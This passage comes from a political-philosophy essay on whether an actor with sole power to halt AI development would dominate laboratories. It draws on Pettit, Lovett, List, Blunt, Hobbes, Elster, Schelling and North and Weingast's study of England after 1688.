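Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, groups Lovett with Christian List as theorists who hold that power is arbitrary only when no impartial rules constrain it from outside. This overstates their similarity, because List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, explicitly sets aside the question of what makes interference arbitrary. But List does precisely distinguish having a rule from being subject to one, and Lovett's definition depends on that distinction.

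List works with possible worlds, which are ways that things might have gone. Let P be the proposition that the halting actor stops no project below its published threshold. There are two stronger claims one could make about P:

OP: P is true in every world that the rules permit.

□P: P is true in every world that is socially possible, given the institutions in place.

An authority can make OP true by issuing a rule, but making □P true requires institutions that prevent breaches. List holds that a law rules only when both OP and □P are true. He imagines a street where theft is common although the law forbids it. Regular police patrols then begin, and anyone who tries to steal is caught at once. The law's wording has not changed, but the law now rules on that street. The halting actor establishes only OP by publishing its rulebook, whereas a constraint in Lovett's sense has to be something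 like □P.

List uses the same distinction to measure a person's freedom in two ways. Someone's capability set contains the options open to them in the actual world, and their rights set contains the options open to them in all the relevant possible worlds. List compares a rich dictatorship, whose ruler happens to let people do a great deal, with a poor republic whose constitution guarantees a few options. The dictator's subjects have large capability sets but empty rights sets. The republic's citizens have smaller capability sets, but their rights sets include everything in them. Even if an indulgent halting actor let an AI laboratory train any model it wanted, the laboratory would be in the same position as the dictator's subjects.

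List uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to show that robust guarantees can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. In a version adapted to AI, either of two laboratories, North or South, could carry out one large training run. North is cautious and would prefer that nobody did the run, but it would rather do the run itself than leave it to South. South is enthusiastic. It would most like North to do the run, because it thinks North needs the experience, and would least like nobody to do it. Suppose the law guarantees each laboratory the choice between doing the run itself and nobody doing it. North's choice ranks "nobody" above "North", and South's choice ranks "South" above "nobody". Both laboratories prefer "North" to "South", so a society that respects unanimous preferences must rank "North" above "South". The resulting ranking is circular, with "North" above "South",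 "South" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "North".

List adapts Sen's result to show that, if people may have any preferences whatever, no constitution can both guarantee even two people one such choice each and respect every unanimous preference. One could avoid this problem by requiring only that the conflicting combinations of preferences be improbable. List doubts that this would satisfy republicans, who want protection that does not depend on what others happen to prefer. He concludes that they may have to accept a narrower range of freedoms to make those freedoms robust. The result is a reason not to expect many unconditional guarantees from halting rules, though it does not show that such rules cannot bind.

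List says that the rule of law is more robust when people comply across a wider range of possible worlds, but he does not say how wide the range must be. It cannot include every conceivable world, because we can always imagine an official who would break a given rule whatever the consequences. If that were enough to show that the rule did not constrain officials, no rule would constrain them.

### Which possibilities can people ignore?

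Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, propose a way of deciding which possibilities matter. They begin with a simple game between two agents, A and B, which fits the halting actor (A) and a laboratory (B) well. Suppose B is deciding whether to train a harmless model that the rules allow. Before B decides, A chooses whether to intervene, for example by threatening to wreck B's computers. B's payoff is 2 if it trains without intervention, 1 if it doesn't train, and 0 if it trains after A has intervened, so B will give up the project if A intervenes. Stopping the project gives A a payoff of v, but intervening reduces A's payoff by c. A therefore gets v − c by intervening and 0 by leaving B alone, and it will intervene if v is greater than c.

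In this game, v measures only how much A wants B not to train the model, while the cost c comes from A's circumstances, including the law. An actor with a mild dislike of the laboratory will stop the project if c is 2, but only an obsessive will if c is 1,000. Kinder leaders would lower v, but as with Pettit's friendly doorkeeper, that does not make the laboratory free. A cost high enough to deter nearly every actor that might occupy the position does help.

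"Nearly" is needed because, however high the cost, some value of v exceeds it. Ingham and Lovett call each possible set of preferences a "type" of A. They reject the view that no logically possible type is ignorable, because it would make freedom impossible. They hold instead that people can ignore a type if making it common knowledge that A was not of that type would change nothing of practical importance. In their example, two friends share a house, and one could conceivably want to imprison the other badly enough to accept a long jail sentence. But if everyone somehow learned that this friend was not like that, nobody would act differently, because everyone already behaves as if it were so. The law is therefore a sufficient constraint.

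A slave owner who wants to stop a slave from doing something also has to make an effort. He must get out of his chair, cross the lawn in the hot sun and give instructions to the foreman. The slave has good reason to wonder whether he would bother, and to try to please him in case he would. If it became common knowledge that he wouldn't, she could stop trying to please him. But he dominates her because she can't ignore the possibility that he would make the effort.

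Ingham and Lovett also argue that certainty about a person's character is not enough to prevent domination. Suppose the law lets husbands forbid their wives to take jobs, but one wife is sure her husband never would. Employers who do not know this will not bother to recruit her, and since she expects as much, she has less reason to learn a trade. Even if the employers do know, she may not know that they know. Only common knowledge of his character would end all this caution, and because it would change a good deal, the husband still dominates her without it.

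Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, doubt that this example separates domination from the probability of interference. There is no chance that the husband will stop his wife from working, but a high chance that somebody will, because the employers will turn her away. Anyone who counted all the people likely to get in her way would reach the right verdict by probability alone. A republican could answer that the employers turn her away only because of the power that the law gives her husband. That is true and identifies what ought to change, but it does not show that a careful liberal would overlook her loss of freedom. Liberals can count a loss even in the case of the slave who has to flatter her master in order to go out, since she cannot both go out and keep her dignity.

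Their other criticism is more damaging. They describe a terminally ill woman, in a society where husbands may lock up their wives, who is so depressed that neither she nor anyone else cares whether she leaves the house. If it became common knowledge that her husband would never lock her in, nobody would behave differently. By the 2019 test, the types of husband who would lock her in are therefore ignorable and his power is sufficiently constrained, even though he could lock her in tomorrow if he chose. People resigned to a power may ignore it as completely as people who are safe from it. Researchers who had given up hope of running a large project might ignore the halting actor's moods, but this would not be evidence that anything constrained the actor.

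Jafarov and Huseynli also suggest, in a note, that on Lovett's procedural view a husband's power would not be arbitrary where the law allows him to use it at will. This seems to be a mistake, because a law that lets a man do as he likes gives him a power without constraining it. In the same way, if the halting actor's only published rule were that it may stop any project it considers dangerous, that rule would not constrain it.

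### What changed in 2022

The case of the ill woman is a counterexample to defining sufficient constraint as ignorability, as Ingham and Lovett did in 2019. According to Effert's (2024) review of Lovett's 2022 book, *The Well-Ordered Republic*, Lovett treats ignorability there only as an indicator of suitable control. An indicator can still be useful even if it misleads in unusual cases.

The book also gives a new definition, on which someone's choice is subject to domination to the extent that another agent has "the uncontrolled ability to intentionally frustrate that choice". Effert reports that Lovett dropped "arbitrary" because it is commonly misread as meaning unpredictable or unfair, or as describing how people use their power. The new definition doesn't mention a social relationship, so it is less open to Cotton's objection about the factory. Lovett also no longer requires the dominating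 party to be stronger, since two evenly matched gunslingers might each be at the other's mercy. This change makes no difference to the case of an actor who alone can halt AI development.

Pettit had switched to "uncontrolled" ten years earlier, but he and Lovett mean different things by it. Pettit requires that the people subject to a power control it, while Lovett holds that "any sort of public constraint" on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might be suitable. This is at least as permissive as Lovett's earlier formula, and apparently more so, because a constraint no longer has to be a rule, a procedure or a goal. A widely shared social norm, backed by the prospect of disgrace, could presumably count.

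Popular control is now a separate principle. Effert lists it alongside the priority of reducing domination and the rule of law, which requires all public coercion to be subject to law. The 2019 article helps to explain why Lovett would want it. Laws can constrain most people because officials enforce them, but something has to make the most powerful officials respect the law themselves. Ingham and Lovett argue that citizens can do this, provided that they have the means to punish abuses and are disposed to use them. Judges and central bankers may not need popular control, since conventions, legal limits or other oversight may be enough. Lovett can therefore deny that "uncontrolled" means "not controlled by the people" and still hold that little besides popular control is likely to constrain the most powerful officials.

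Lovett also seems less sure than he was about discretion. The 2019 article gives a central bank's freedom to set interest rates as an example of discretion that popular control may move from one place to another without removing, and leaves open whether such discretion always involves some domination. The 2022 book is firmer about lawmaking. It argues that law itself need not dominate anyone, but that the power to make and change it always does to some degree, even in a full democracy, because a majority can alter the rules for everyone. Lovett thinks this domination may be worth accepting where participation is inclusive and up-to-date laws prevent more domination than the power to make them creates. Effert notes that Lovett calls this the most vexed problem in republican theory. Lovett clearly breaks here with Pettit, who holds that equally shared control would remove the domination.

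### What the halting actor would have to show

Lovett did not have a halting actor in mind, so its burden of proof has to be inferred from his definitions.

Under Lovett's 2010 and 2012 version, the actor would have to identify something outside itself that made its rules effective, such as a court whose orders its technicians would obey or a penalty it could not avoid by changing its mind. It would also have to show that this constraint would hold under new leaders, in an emergency, when it was offered a bribe, and when it badly wanted to stop a particular laboratory. The laboratories would have to know about the constraint and know that others knew. Where the rules left the actor discretion, known goals and limits on its means would have to guide its decisions, and it would have to answer for how it used its discretion. A good record of compliance would be relevant only as evidence about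 the constraint.

That list is demanding, but it omits much of what Pettit would require. Lovett would not require the actor to show that anybody had consented to its rules, that AI developers had a say in them, or even that they were fair. Meeting his requirements only in part would still reduce domination. If outsiders could reliably prevent improper halts of small university projects but not of frontier training runs, the actor would dominate the universities less than the frontier companies.

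Under the 2022 version, the actor could appeal to a wider range of public constraints, including norms and the prospect of disgrace. To judge whether these constraints were strong enough, an investigator could look at how people behaved around the actor. Investors might insist on a discount in case of an improper halt, or researchers might tone down their criticism of the actor before applying for permission to start a project. If they would stop taking these precautions on learning for certain that the actor would never break its rules, its rule-breaking types are not ignorable and the constraints are probably too weak. If nobody took such precautions, that would be encouraging, but the investigator would have to check that people were not simply resigned or badly informed.

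In other respects the later version is more demanding. The halting actor's leaders, like a state's highest officials, would have nobody above them to enforce the rules. If Lovett's principle of popular control applies to such officials, it presumably applies to these leaders too, even if they run a company and hold no public office. And if they could rewrite the halting rules, they would have a lawmaking power, which on Lovett's view is dominating to some extent no matter who holds it. The actor would then have to show that its rules, and its ability to revise them, prevented more domination than they created. Preventing a catastrophe would be a strong argument for its power, but it would count here only to the extent that the catastrophe would have left people under someone's uncontrolled power.

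## Does a power that follows rules written by its holder still dominate?

Suppose the halting actor meets Lovett's demands in full, so that something outside it reliably holds it to its published rules and everyone knows this. Whether anything could do that to an actor that nobody else can stop is a separate question. The actor still wrote the rules alone, and a laboratory director might object to that even if the actor never broke them. Pettit would call her objection a complaint of domination. On Lovett's account of 2010 and 2012, she may well have a complaint, but not one of domination.

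### Privilege in writing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination quotes a case from Lovett's 2012 article. One group in a society holds most of the power and uses it over everyone else as it pleases. The other groups, too weak to challenge it, ask only that it write down its rights and privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group eventually agrees, because it expects to lose very little under rules designed for its own benefit.

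Lovett offers this as evidence that public, enforced rules can reduce domination even when the people living under them had no say in them. Suppose the code entitles a landowner to a tenth of each tenant's harvest. Before the code, a landowner who disliked a tenant could take the whole harvest. Now, if he takes a fifth, the tenant can go to court and win. She can plan for next year, and she has less reason to flatter him. The constraint would also hold if the landowner turned hostile, which is what Pettit requires of a check on a doorkeeper.

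Lovett had gone further in the 2010 book. He was willing to say that Jim Crow segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might not have dominated anyone if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though he did not deny that the actual regimes did. The encyclopedia's entry adds that the rule-governed versions would obviously still be oppressive, but that some political evil other than domination might explain why.

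Both verdicts depend on what the rules contain, not only on how strictly officials follow them. If the code also let a landowner order any tenant off the road whenever he liked, judges could enforce this clause impartially and tenants on the road would still be at the landowners' mercy. Lovett's definition counts this power as arbitrary, because no rule limits whom the landowner may order off. On that definition, apartheid could be free of domination only if it left white officials, employers and neighbours almost no discretion over black people's lives. Few real codes of privilege have been that restrictive, but the idea is coherent, so the disagreement with Pettit remains.

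Blunt describes a regime in which a white minority writes discriminatory laws and sets up an independent judiciary to apply them. The laws shut everyone else out of political power, good schools, many jobs and some beaches, but people know exactly how the law treats them, and no official can do anything worse to them than it prescribes. Blunt expects many readers to feel that this regime still dominates people. Blunt reports that Lovett would have them revise that feeling, on the grounds that institutional discrimination may be unfair without being dominating, and that a concept stretched to cover every political wrong would be less useful.

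The feeling about apartheid is hard to use as evidence for either side, because apartheid is bad in so many respects that one cannot easily tell which of them causes it. Pettit makes a similar point in another dispute, quoting Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". A cleaner test would remove the racism and cruelty and leave only the fact that one party wrote the rules, and the case of the halting actor comes close to this.

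### Who sets the terms

Blunt reduces the dispute to whether outside control of a power must belong to the people it affects, as Pettit requires, or may belong to anyone. The judges in Lovett's case satisfy only Lovett's definition. They check the powerful group for the benefit of the others, but the others did not appoint and cannot instruct them.

Blunt sides with Pettit, drawing two distinctions about the source of power and the site of domination. Power is personal if it comes from what someone has, such as a gun, and social if it comes from institutions, as a slaveholder's power mostly does. Domination is interactional if one party can treat the other as it likes within their relationship, and systemic if the arbitrary power lies in setting the terms of that relationship. A slave suffers interactional domination because her owner decides from day to day what happens to her. Under rule-governed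 apartheid, nobody has that latitude, but the white minority still decides everyone else's status and the others have no means of disputing it, so Blunt finds systemic domination there.

Blunt imagines a gunman who stops a passer-by and demands his money or his life, to show that this does not require a state. The gunman has brought an accomplice, who will hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots someone who has paid. The passer-by can now hand over his wallet and be confident of surviving. An effective, public rule constrains the gunman, so Blunt argues that, by Lovett's account, the gunman does not dominate the passer-by. Yet the gunman imposed the rule in the first place, and the accomplice does not change that.

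This example does less damage to Lovett than it seems. Nothing constrained the gunman when he chose whom to stop and what to demand, so Lovett can say that the gunman had arbitrary power over the passer-by until then, and used it. If the gunman can now add a rule demanding the passer-by's coat, and the accomplice will enforce that rule too, the passer-by is still at his mercy and Lovett has every reason to say so. If the gunman cannot add anything, the passer-by has suffered a serious wrong in losing his wallet, but his position is not much like having a master, because the gunman can do nothing more to him.

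The halting actor resembles this gunman more than it resembles the apartheid state, at least in the source of its power. It can halt projects because of what it has, and no institution gave it the role. A treaty that created the actor would make the source social. Its rules set the terms on which laboratories may keep using their own computers. Its staff resemble an admissions officer in another of Blunt's examples. She works in a country with an established church and turns away a student from an independent one because the law bars such students from the best universities. Blunt calls her an agent of domination, since she helps to keep the system going, but not a dominating agent, since she has no choice about whom to admit. A technician who switched off an oversized training run would be in the same position, so a laboratory would have nothing to gain by charming the technician, though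 it may have a good deal to gain by charming whoever set the size limit.

Blunt also thinks that people under rule-governed apartheid must fail Pettit's eyeball test, because they know that the law marks them as inferior and that they cannot dispute it. It isn't clear that they must, because the test concerns whether people have reason for fear or deference. Official inferiority is humiliating and gives people good reason for anger, but it gives them reason for fear or deference only if somebody could still make their position worse.

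The philosopher Christopher McCammon's idea of deliberative isolation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, helps to explain why both sides seem partly right. Power is deliberatively isolated when the only check on it is the holder's own sense of what is best. In the encyclopedia's example of the stocks, the rule that forbids A to whip B makes A's power less isolated, because A no longer settles the matter alone. B benefits from the rule despite having had no vote on it.

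But a whole group can be isolated in the same way. Under Jim Crow and apartheid, white people had a say in the rules and black people did not, so the rules reflected only white people's view of how things should be. Measures that make each member less isolated may even strengthen the group. A landowner who has to follow the landowners' code cannot act on private spite, but he can now rely on every other landowner to follow it too.

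The same could happen inside a halting actor. It might have an ethics board, a legal department and a rule that no director can order a halt alone, so that no single person's opinion was decisive, but the organisation would still be consulting only itself. Inviting outside comments would not change this if the actor could dismiss them all, because its own judgement would remain the only check. The encyclopedia's entry on republicanism lists McCammon among the writers who favour some version of the democratic view, although the part of the idea that concerns individuals supports Lovett.

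### Rules that their author can rewrite

Lovett's case of written privilege leaves open whether the powerful group can change its code. If it can, the landowners may make next year's code harsher for tenants who annoy them, and judges who enforce the code perfectly would put every bad amendment into effect at once. If no rule or procedure governed amendments, the power to amend would also be arbitrary by Lovett's 2010 definition. In a later book, Lovett also claims that a power to make law always dominates to some degree. Lovett and Pettit would therefore largely agree that an actor that can rewrite its rules at will dominates people, but they would differ on the remedy. Lovett could accept an effective rule that limited amendments, whoever wrote it, while Pettit would want the people subject to the rules to control how they change.

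The harder case is an actor that cannot change its rules at all. Blunt retells Lovett's argument that domination needs a living dominator. In it, the law of an island permits slavery, but one night all the slaveholders become convinced that owning people is wrong and leave for good. The law still permits slavery, but it makes no sense to say that the slaves remain dominated, because nobody is left who could interfere with them.

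Blunt answers with a case in which a legislator lays down the laws of apartheid and promptly dies. Machines with no will of their own enforce the laws, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group has no more influence over the system than anyone else, so it does not dominate the others, and neither do the machines or the dead legislator. Blunt tentatively suggests that this might be "pure" systemic domination.

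The suggestion does not fit Blunt's own final definition, which requires an agent with the capacity to interfere. But the machines in his case keep people out of schools and jobs, whereas nobody enforces the law on Lovett's island, so the former slaves can do as they like. Lovett's example shows that an unenforced law does not dominate anyone, but it leaves open whether an enforced law does so once its author has gone.

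Pettit worries that a state run by a robot would put later generations under the will of whoever installed it. This suggests a better explanation than Blunt's. On this view, a person can be under the will of someone who is no longer there. For example, an heir may be unable to sell the family house because of a clause his grandfather put in a trust. The heir has a grievance, but he does not need his grandfather's permission for anything, since nobody can give it, and he cannot improve his position by flattery. Dependence on permission and the temptation to flatter are two of republicans' main long-standing objections to masters, and both disappear when nobody can change the rule. The charge of domination is therefore much weaker here than it is against an author who can still revise the rule.

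This helps Lovett's account less in practice than in theory, because rules for halting AI would go out of date. A limit on computing power that caught only dangerous projects one year might catch harmless ones a few years later, or miss dangerous ones as developers learned to build them with less computing power. Someone would need the power to revise the limit, and Pettit's complaint applies most strongly to that power.

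### A test of whose interests the rules serve

Samuel Arnold and John Harris take a third position, which they call interest substantivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard it as Pettit's earliest and best view of what makes power non-arbitrary. On this view, whether power is non-arbitrary depends on whether it tracks the interests of the public, meaning what is good for everyone as citizens, and not on whether the public controls it.

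This position gives the expected answer, that apartheid dominates, without needing to discuss sites or sources. Even if apartheid's rules bind perfectly, they serve one group at the expense of another. Written privilege dominates for the same reason. A halting actor that wrote all its own rules would not dominate people if those rules stopped only projects that threatened everyone, and something guaranteed that they would go on doing so. It would dominate people if equally binding rules protected its founders' market share.

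Lovett's objection to defining domination by the common good applies here. He argues that once we know what the common good is, such a definition leaves nothing further to ask about domination in particular. The encyclopedia's entry fairly replies that we could agree completely about the common good and still ask whether anything forces the powerful to keep serving it, since a benevolent master might serve it only for as long as he felt like it.

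The entry also reports an objection that I think harder to meet, if the first person may be excused.

People disagree about what the common good is, so those who disagree with the official version will experience power used in its name as the imposition of someone else's will. This problem is pressing for AI, because some people believe a long pause is plainly in everyone's interest and others believe it would cause deaths by delaying medical research. Nobody can say whether the rules track the public's interests until somebody decides which side is right, and an actor that writes its own rules will already have made that decision.

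Victoria Costa proposes a narrower standard, on which domination might occur only when someone can worsen our choices in ways that are wrong by common-sense standards. Wrecking a harmless project to please a friend would be wrong in this sense. But there is no settled common-sense view of most of the training runs that the holder of the power to halt AI development would have to judge. As the entry notes, Marxists and critical theorists would add that common sense may itself be a product of domination.

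### Four kinds of halting actor

An actor's power can be subject to rules, to control, to both or to neither, which gives four possible actors. Neither Pettit nor Lovett has judged any of them, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from Pettit's control account and Lovett's definition of 2010 and 2012.

| | Those subject to halts share control of the actor equally | Those subject to halts have no control of the actor |
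|---|---|---|
| Effective, commonly known rules bind the actor | Control account: no domination, because the people subject to the power direct it. Procedural account: no domination, because known rules limit what the actor can do. | Control account: domination, because the actor alone chose the terms on which everyone else must work. Procedural account: no domination, because the actor can halt only what the rules allow, whatever it wants. |
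| No effective rules bind the actor | Control account: the people together have no master, but a majority could still single out and dominate one laboratory. Procedural account: domination, because no known rule or goal limits which projects it may halt. | Control account: domination, because the people subject to the power do not direct it. Procedural account: domination, because nothing reliably constrains it. |

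An actor under popular control but without rules might take orders from a world assembly that voted on each halt as it came up. This would not satisfy Pettit, who wants the rule of law as well as democracy. An assembly that could close a laboratory because it disliked the founder would have discriminatory power over that founder. Lovett might consider the assembly slightly less arbitrary if it followed a fixed and well-known voting procedure. Both would want rules for halts, though for different reasons.

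That leaves one real disagreement, over the actor that has effective rules but wrote them alone. Suppose its rules limit the computing power of every training run in the world, and a laboratory director is planning a run just below the limit. Lovett can point out that no one can stop her run and that she needs no one's permission to start it. She can also insult the actor's leaders in public without putting the run at risk. Slaves and colonists would have recognised these freedoms as a large part of what they lacked.

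Pettit would reply that the director is safe only while she stays within a limit that someone else set. Even-handed enforcement does not reduce the actor's discretionary power. Apartheid is a poor illustration of this point, because its laws might already fail Pettit's requirement that laws be universal in form, and because Pettit says that a local council would dominate residents if it could discriminate against one section or subgroup of them. A uniform limit on computing power does not discriminate against anyone, at least if it also binds its author. If the actor still dominates the director, the reason must be who chose the limit and who can change it.

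The better answer depends on the second of those facts. If the actor can change the limit, the director has the same reason as any subject to stay on good terms with it, and her insults on Monday may be unwise after all. If nobody can change it, she has no one to fear, although she has lost a say in her own circumstances.

### Complaints under other names

Lovett can deny that such an actor dominates people and still condemn it. Its rules might be unfair, for example if it set the limit to suit a favoured company. They might also be far stricter than the danger required, which would be an objection to the amount of interference rather than to arbitrary power.

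It is less clear that Lovett can call the rules unjust. Cotton reports that the 2010 book defends a theory of justice as minimising domination. On that theory, a regime that dominates nobody cannot be unjust, however badly its rules treat people. Cotton argues that any ideal concerned with how law structures power gives no reason to prefer one law over another in many cases, and that we need other values, especially egalitarian ones, to ensure the law takes the right form. The codified privileges are an example, since inequality of power determined what the rules said and the rule of law then preserved the result.

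Lovett can reply indirectly that rules which dominate nobody may still leave people exposed to domination by others. People whom the law shuts out of good schools and jobs will have to accept whatever terms an employer offers, and Cotton notes that Lovett favours an unconditional basic income so that workers can leave a dominating boss. Similarly, halting rules that only a few large companies could satisfy would make researchers dependent on those companies. The aim of minimising domination gives Lovett grounds to object to this dependence, but not to the exclusion itself.

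The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls what would remain under rule-governed apartheid "oppression", but that word may not suit Lovett's purpose. According to the entry, the political theorist Iris Marion Young used "oppression" for a diffuse and sometimes unconscious shaping of institutions that leaves some groups unable to understand or express themselves except from the perspective of the privileged. She used "domination" for living under others who can determine the conditions of one's actions without reciprocation. Privilege fixed by written rules looks like domination in her sense, whether or not it is also oppression. The entry adds that few writers have separated the two concepts in this way, and that republicans, including Lovett in 2022, more often assume that a concern with domination can cover wrongs like oppression. That assumption makes it harder to set the apartheid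 case aside as a different kind of evil.

Another candidate is subordination, which Niko Kolodny prefers to domination as the central complaint in politics. As Pettit describes the view, people suffer subordination when they rank beneath someone else in power or regard and at least one of the parties registers this in what they do or feel. This fits apartheid well, since a black South African under perfectly applied laws would still have ranked below every white one. It fits the halting actor badly because Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be one another's superiors, so an organisation cannot subordinate anyone, although its officials might. Officials can avoid doing so by meeting certain conditions, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons and following the rules they impose on others. Kolodny also lists equal influence for everyone, but leaves open whether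 it is strictly necessary.

All these complaints weaken as the rules improve. Suppose the limit is fair and no stricter than necessary, it leaves small laboratories independent of large ones, and the actor's officials behave impeccably. The director could then hardly call the rules unfair or oppressive, and she might not be anyone's inferior. Pettit would say that she still works on terms somebody else chose. A follower of Lovett could reply that she now lacks only a vote, and that she may have good reason to demand one, but that freedom from a master can't be that reason.

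## Can an actor that no one else can stop be bound by its own rules?

Suppose the halting actor has the same fair and public rules as before, but no court, rival or machine makes it keep them. A seventeenth-century argument by Thomas Hobbes implies that the rules would not bind the actor, even if it kept them for decades. If Hobbes was right, the disagreement between Pettit and Lovett matters much less for this actor than it seemed to.

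### Hobbes on the lawmaker

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that the sovereign, the holder of the highest power in a state, is not subject to the state's laws. The sovereign makes the laws and can repeal them, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him. Hobbes thinks this means he is already free of it, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes also argues, about obligation in general, that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Whoever can bind a person can also release that person, as a lender can forgive a debt, so someone who binds only himself can always release himself.

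Hobbes thought that every state must have such a sovereign, and he had little patience with lawyers who wanted to put a check on one. He reasons in the same chapter that anyone with the right to dissolve an assembly also has the right to control it, and to control whatever it controls. If nobody has that right, the assembly itself is sovereign. Either way, some person or assembly answers to no one. Republicans can accept much of this reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion, because they object to any power that answers to no one.

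The argument applies easily to an actor that can rewrite its halting rules at will. If it wants to stop a permitted project, it can amend the rule, stop the project and remain in compliance. A long record of good behaviour does not change this. Hobbes holds that an old custom has the force of law only because the sovereign silently consents to it, and that the real author of an inherited law is whoever now keeps it in force. On this view, halting rules that had stood for thirty years would have lasted only because the actor chose not to change them.

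But there are two ways to answer the argument. One is to deny that the lawmaker can repeal the law "when he pleaseth", as Hobbes puts it. A lawmaker who has to wait a year or get other people's agreement cannot free himself from the law whenever he wants.

The actor could also bind itself to someone else, for example by signing a treaty with every AI laboratory in which it promises never to halt a run below the published limit. Only the laboratories could then release it from the promise, so it could no longer escape by repealing the rule. But since nobody can stop the actor, it could still break the promise, and an improper halt would be unlawful but just as easy as before. The treaty would matter to Hobbes, who was asking about legal subjection, but much less to republicans, who ask what the powerful are able to do.

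The argument therefore threatens Lovett's account as well as Pettit's. Lovett is less strict than Pettit about who must constrain a power-holder, but he too denies that the power-holder can do it alone. Under a strict reading of sole capacity, nobody else can do it either. The two accounts disagree about an actor that has effective rules but is under no popular control, and it now looks as if no such actor could exist.

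That conclusion is slightly too quick, because sole capacity combines two claims: that nobody else can halt AI development, and that nobody can prevent the actor from halting it. The first can be true without the second. A town's fire brigade might own all the hoses and still need a magistrate's key to open the hydrants. Similarly, the halting actor might be the only party able to order a halt even though something else blocked improper orders. It would then have given up the second part of its sole capacity, but its supporters may have wanted only the first.

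### Resolve, reputation, enforcement and removal

The political theorist Jon Elster defined self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves when they act now to make it more likely that they will behave in a certain way later, and they must do so by setting off a causal process in the outside world. Just deciding to behave that way is not enough. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he plugged his sailors' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. The wax mattered as much as the rope, because sailors who heard his orders might have obeyed them. An actor with the sole power to halt AI development would likewise need subordinates who would not follow its orders to break its rules, for as long as the rules were supposed to last.

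An actor that relies on its own resolve to follow its rules is not bound by them. Neither Pettit nor Lovett counts resolve as a check, however sincere the actor is.

Reputation is different, because the cost of losing it comes from other people. Lovett can accept it as a constraint if it is reliable and publicly known, especially under his broader definition of 2022. Pettit can accept it as one of the ways in which people make interference costly, provided that those subject to the power can use it to steer what the power-holder does. The difficulty is its strength. In a standard economic model of repeated dealings, an actor keeps its word as long as

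g ≤ b × δ / (1 − δ)

Here g is what the actor would gain from a single breach, b is what other people's trust is worth to it in each later year, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, trust worth 1 a year will deter a breach worth up to 9. If δ falls to 0.5, the same trust will deter a breach worth only up to 1. An emergency lowers δ, because an actor that fears disaster this month cares little about its reputation in ten years. The halting actor's position also lowers b, since it may need very little from the people whose trust it would lose if it has its own computers and nobody can overthrow it.

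Outside enforcement works whether or not the actor needs anyone's trust. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that corporations have a legal right to be sued. Without it, a company could not make a promise that a lender would believe. In a 1984 article on self-command, Schelling described a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addicts. A doctor could leave a letter there confessing the addiction to the state's medical board, and the clinic would mail it if a laboratory test showed that the doctor had used cocaine again.

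Both Pettit and Lovett accept checks of this kind. Lovett would want to know that the clinic would actually post the letter. Pettit would also ask who directs the clinic. In the doctor's case it is the patient, who set the terms. With a halting actor, the laboratories and everyone else it could halt need the protection, so they would have to share control of the enforcer. But any enforcer able to impose a penalty that the actor could not ignore would already be a partial exception to sole capacity.

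Finally, the actor could give up its ability to halt some projects, for instance by dismantling its means of reaching small university computers. On both accounts, it would then not dominate those projects, because an actor has no power over a project it cannot interfere with. But a dangerous project might move to the computers the actor could no longer reach.

Schelling's work also gives a reason for caution, because he was mostly interested in commitment as a way to gain an advantage over others. A negotiator who cannot back down often gets the better bargain, and an army that has burned the bridge behind it makes a more convincing threat to stand and fight. A halting actor has a similar reason to make it impossible to spare any run above its limit, since laboratories that know it can't relent will not try to beg or bribe it. Republicans are more worried about runs below the limit, where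 the actor has less to gain by binding itself. It does gain something, because, as Schelling noted in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat works only if people believe that obeying will spare them. But an actor that can stop laboratories by force does not depend much on their obedience. It could therefore bind itself to halt every run above the limit without binding itself to leave any other run alone.

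In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier comparison between Ulysses and a nation that adopts a constitution. He argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations, and that a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce the limits it sets for itself. The actor's founders might well succeed in restricting their successors, who are different people with different wants, but someone would still have to enforce the restriction after the founders had gone.

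### England after 1688

The best-known study of how a ruler came to keep its promises is *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They begin with England's Stuart kings, who were always short of money and unreliable about repaying loans. The kings forced wealthy subjects to lend, changed the terms of loans afterwards and dismissed judges who stood in their way. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying bankers to whom the Crown owed more than a million pounds. North and Weingast argue that concern for their credit did not restrain the kings enough because a ruler whose survival is in danger values money now over the ability to borrow later, which corresponds to too low a δ in the model above.

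In the revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William and Mary, and Parliament gained the upper hand in public finance. Lenders were soon offering the government far more money, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans also fell, from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent by the 1730s.

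North and Weingast attribute this to limits on the Crown rather than to William's character. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and Parliament met regularly and watched how the money was spent. The king lost the power to suspend laws and, after 1701, to dismiss judges as he pleased. People also remembered that two kings had lost their thrones within forty years, one of them by execution. The constitutional documents of the period constrained the king because he had reason to fear what Parliament would do if he ignored them.

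Lovett can accept this as a clear case of effective constraint. Pettit would add that only a small propertied minority chose the House of Commons, so most English people had no share in the control. On either view, the constraint came from a body that could stop the king, and an actor with the sole power to halt AI development faces no such body.

Hobbes would have said that the revolution only moved sovereign power from the king to Parliament, which could now cheat lenders itself. North and Weingast reply that the Crown, the Lords and the Commons could each block a change, that the courts were more independent than before, and that many members of Parliament had commercial interests that a default would have hurt. Nobody stood above this system, but no part of it could rewrite a loan alone. This is a better model for an actor with the power to halt AI development than a supreme court with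 an army, because it shows how a power could face effective checks without an endless series of higher powers.

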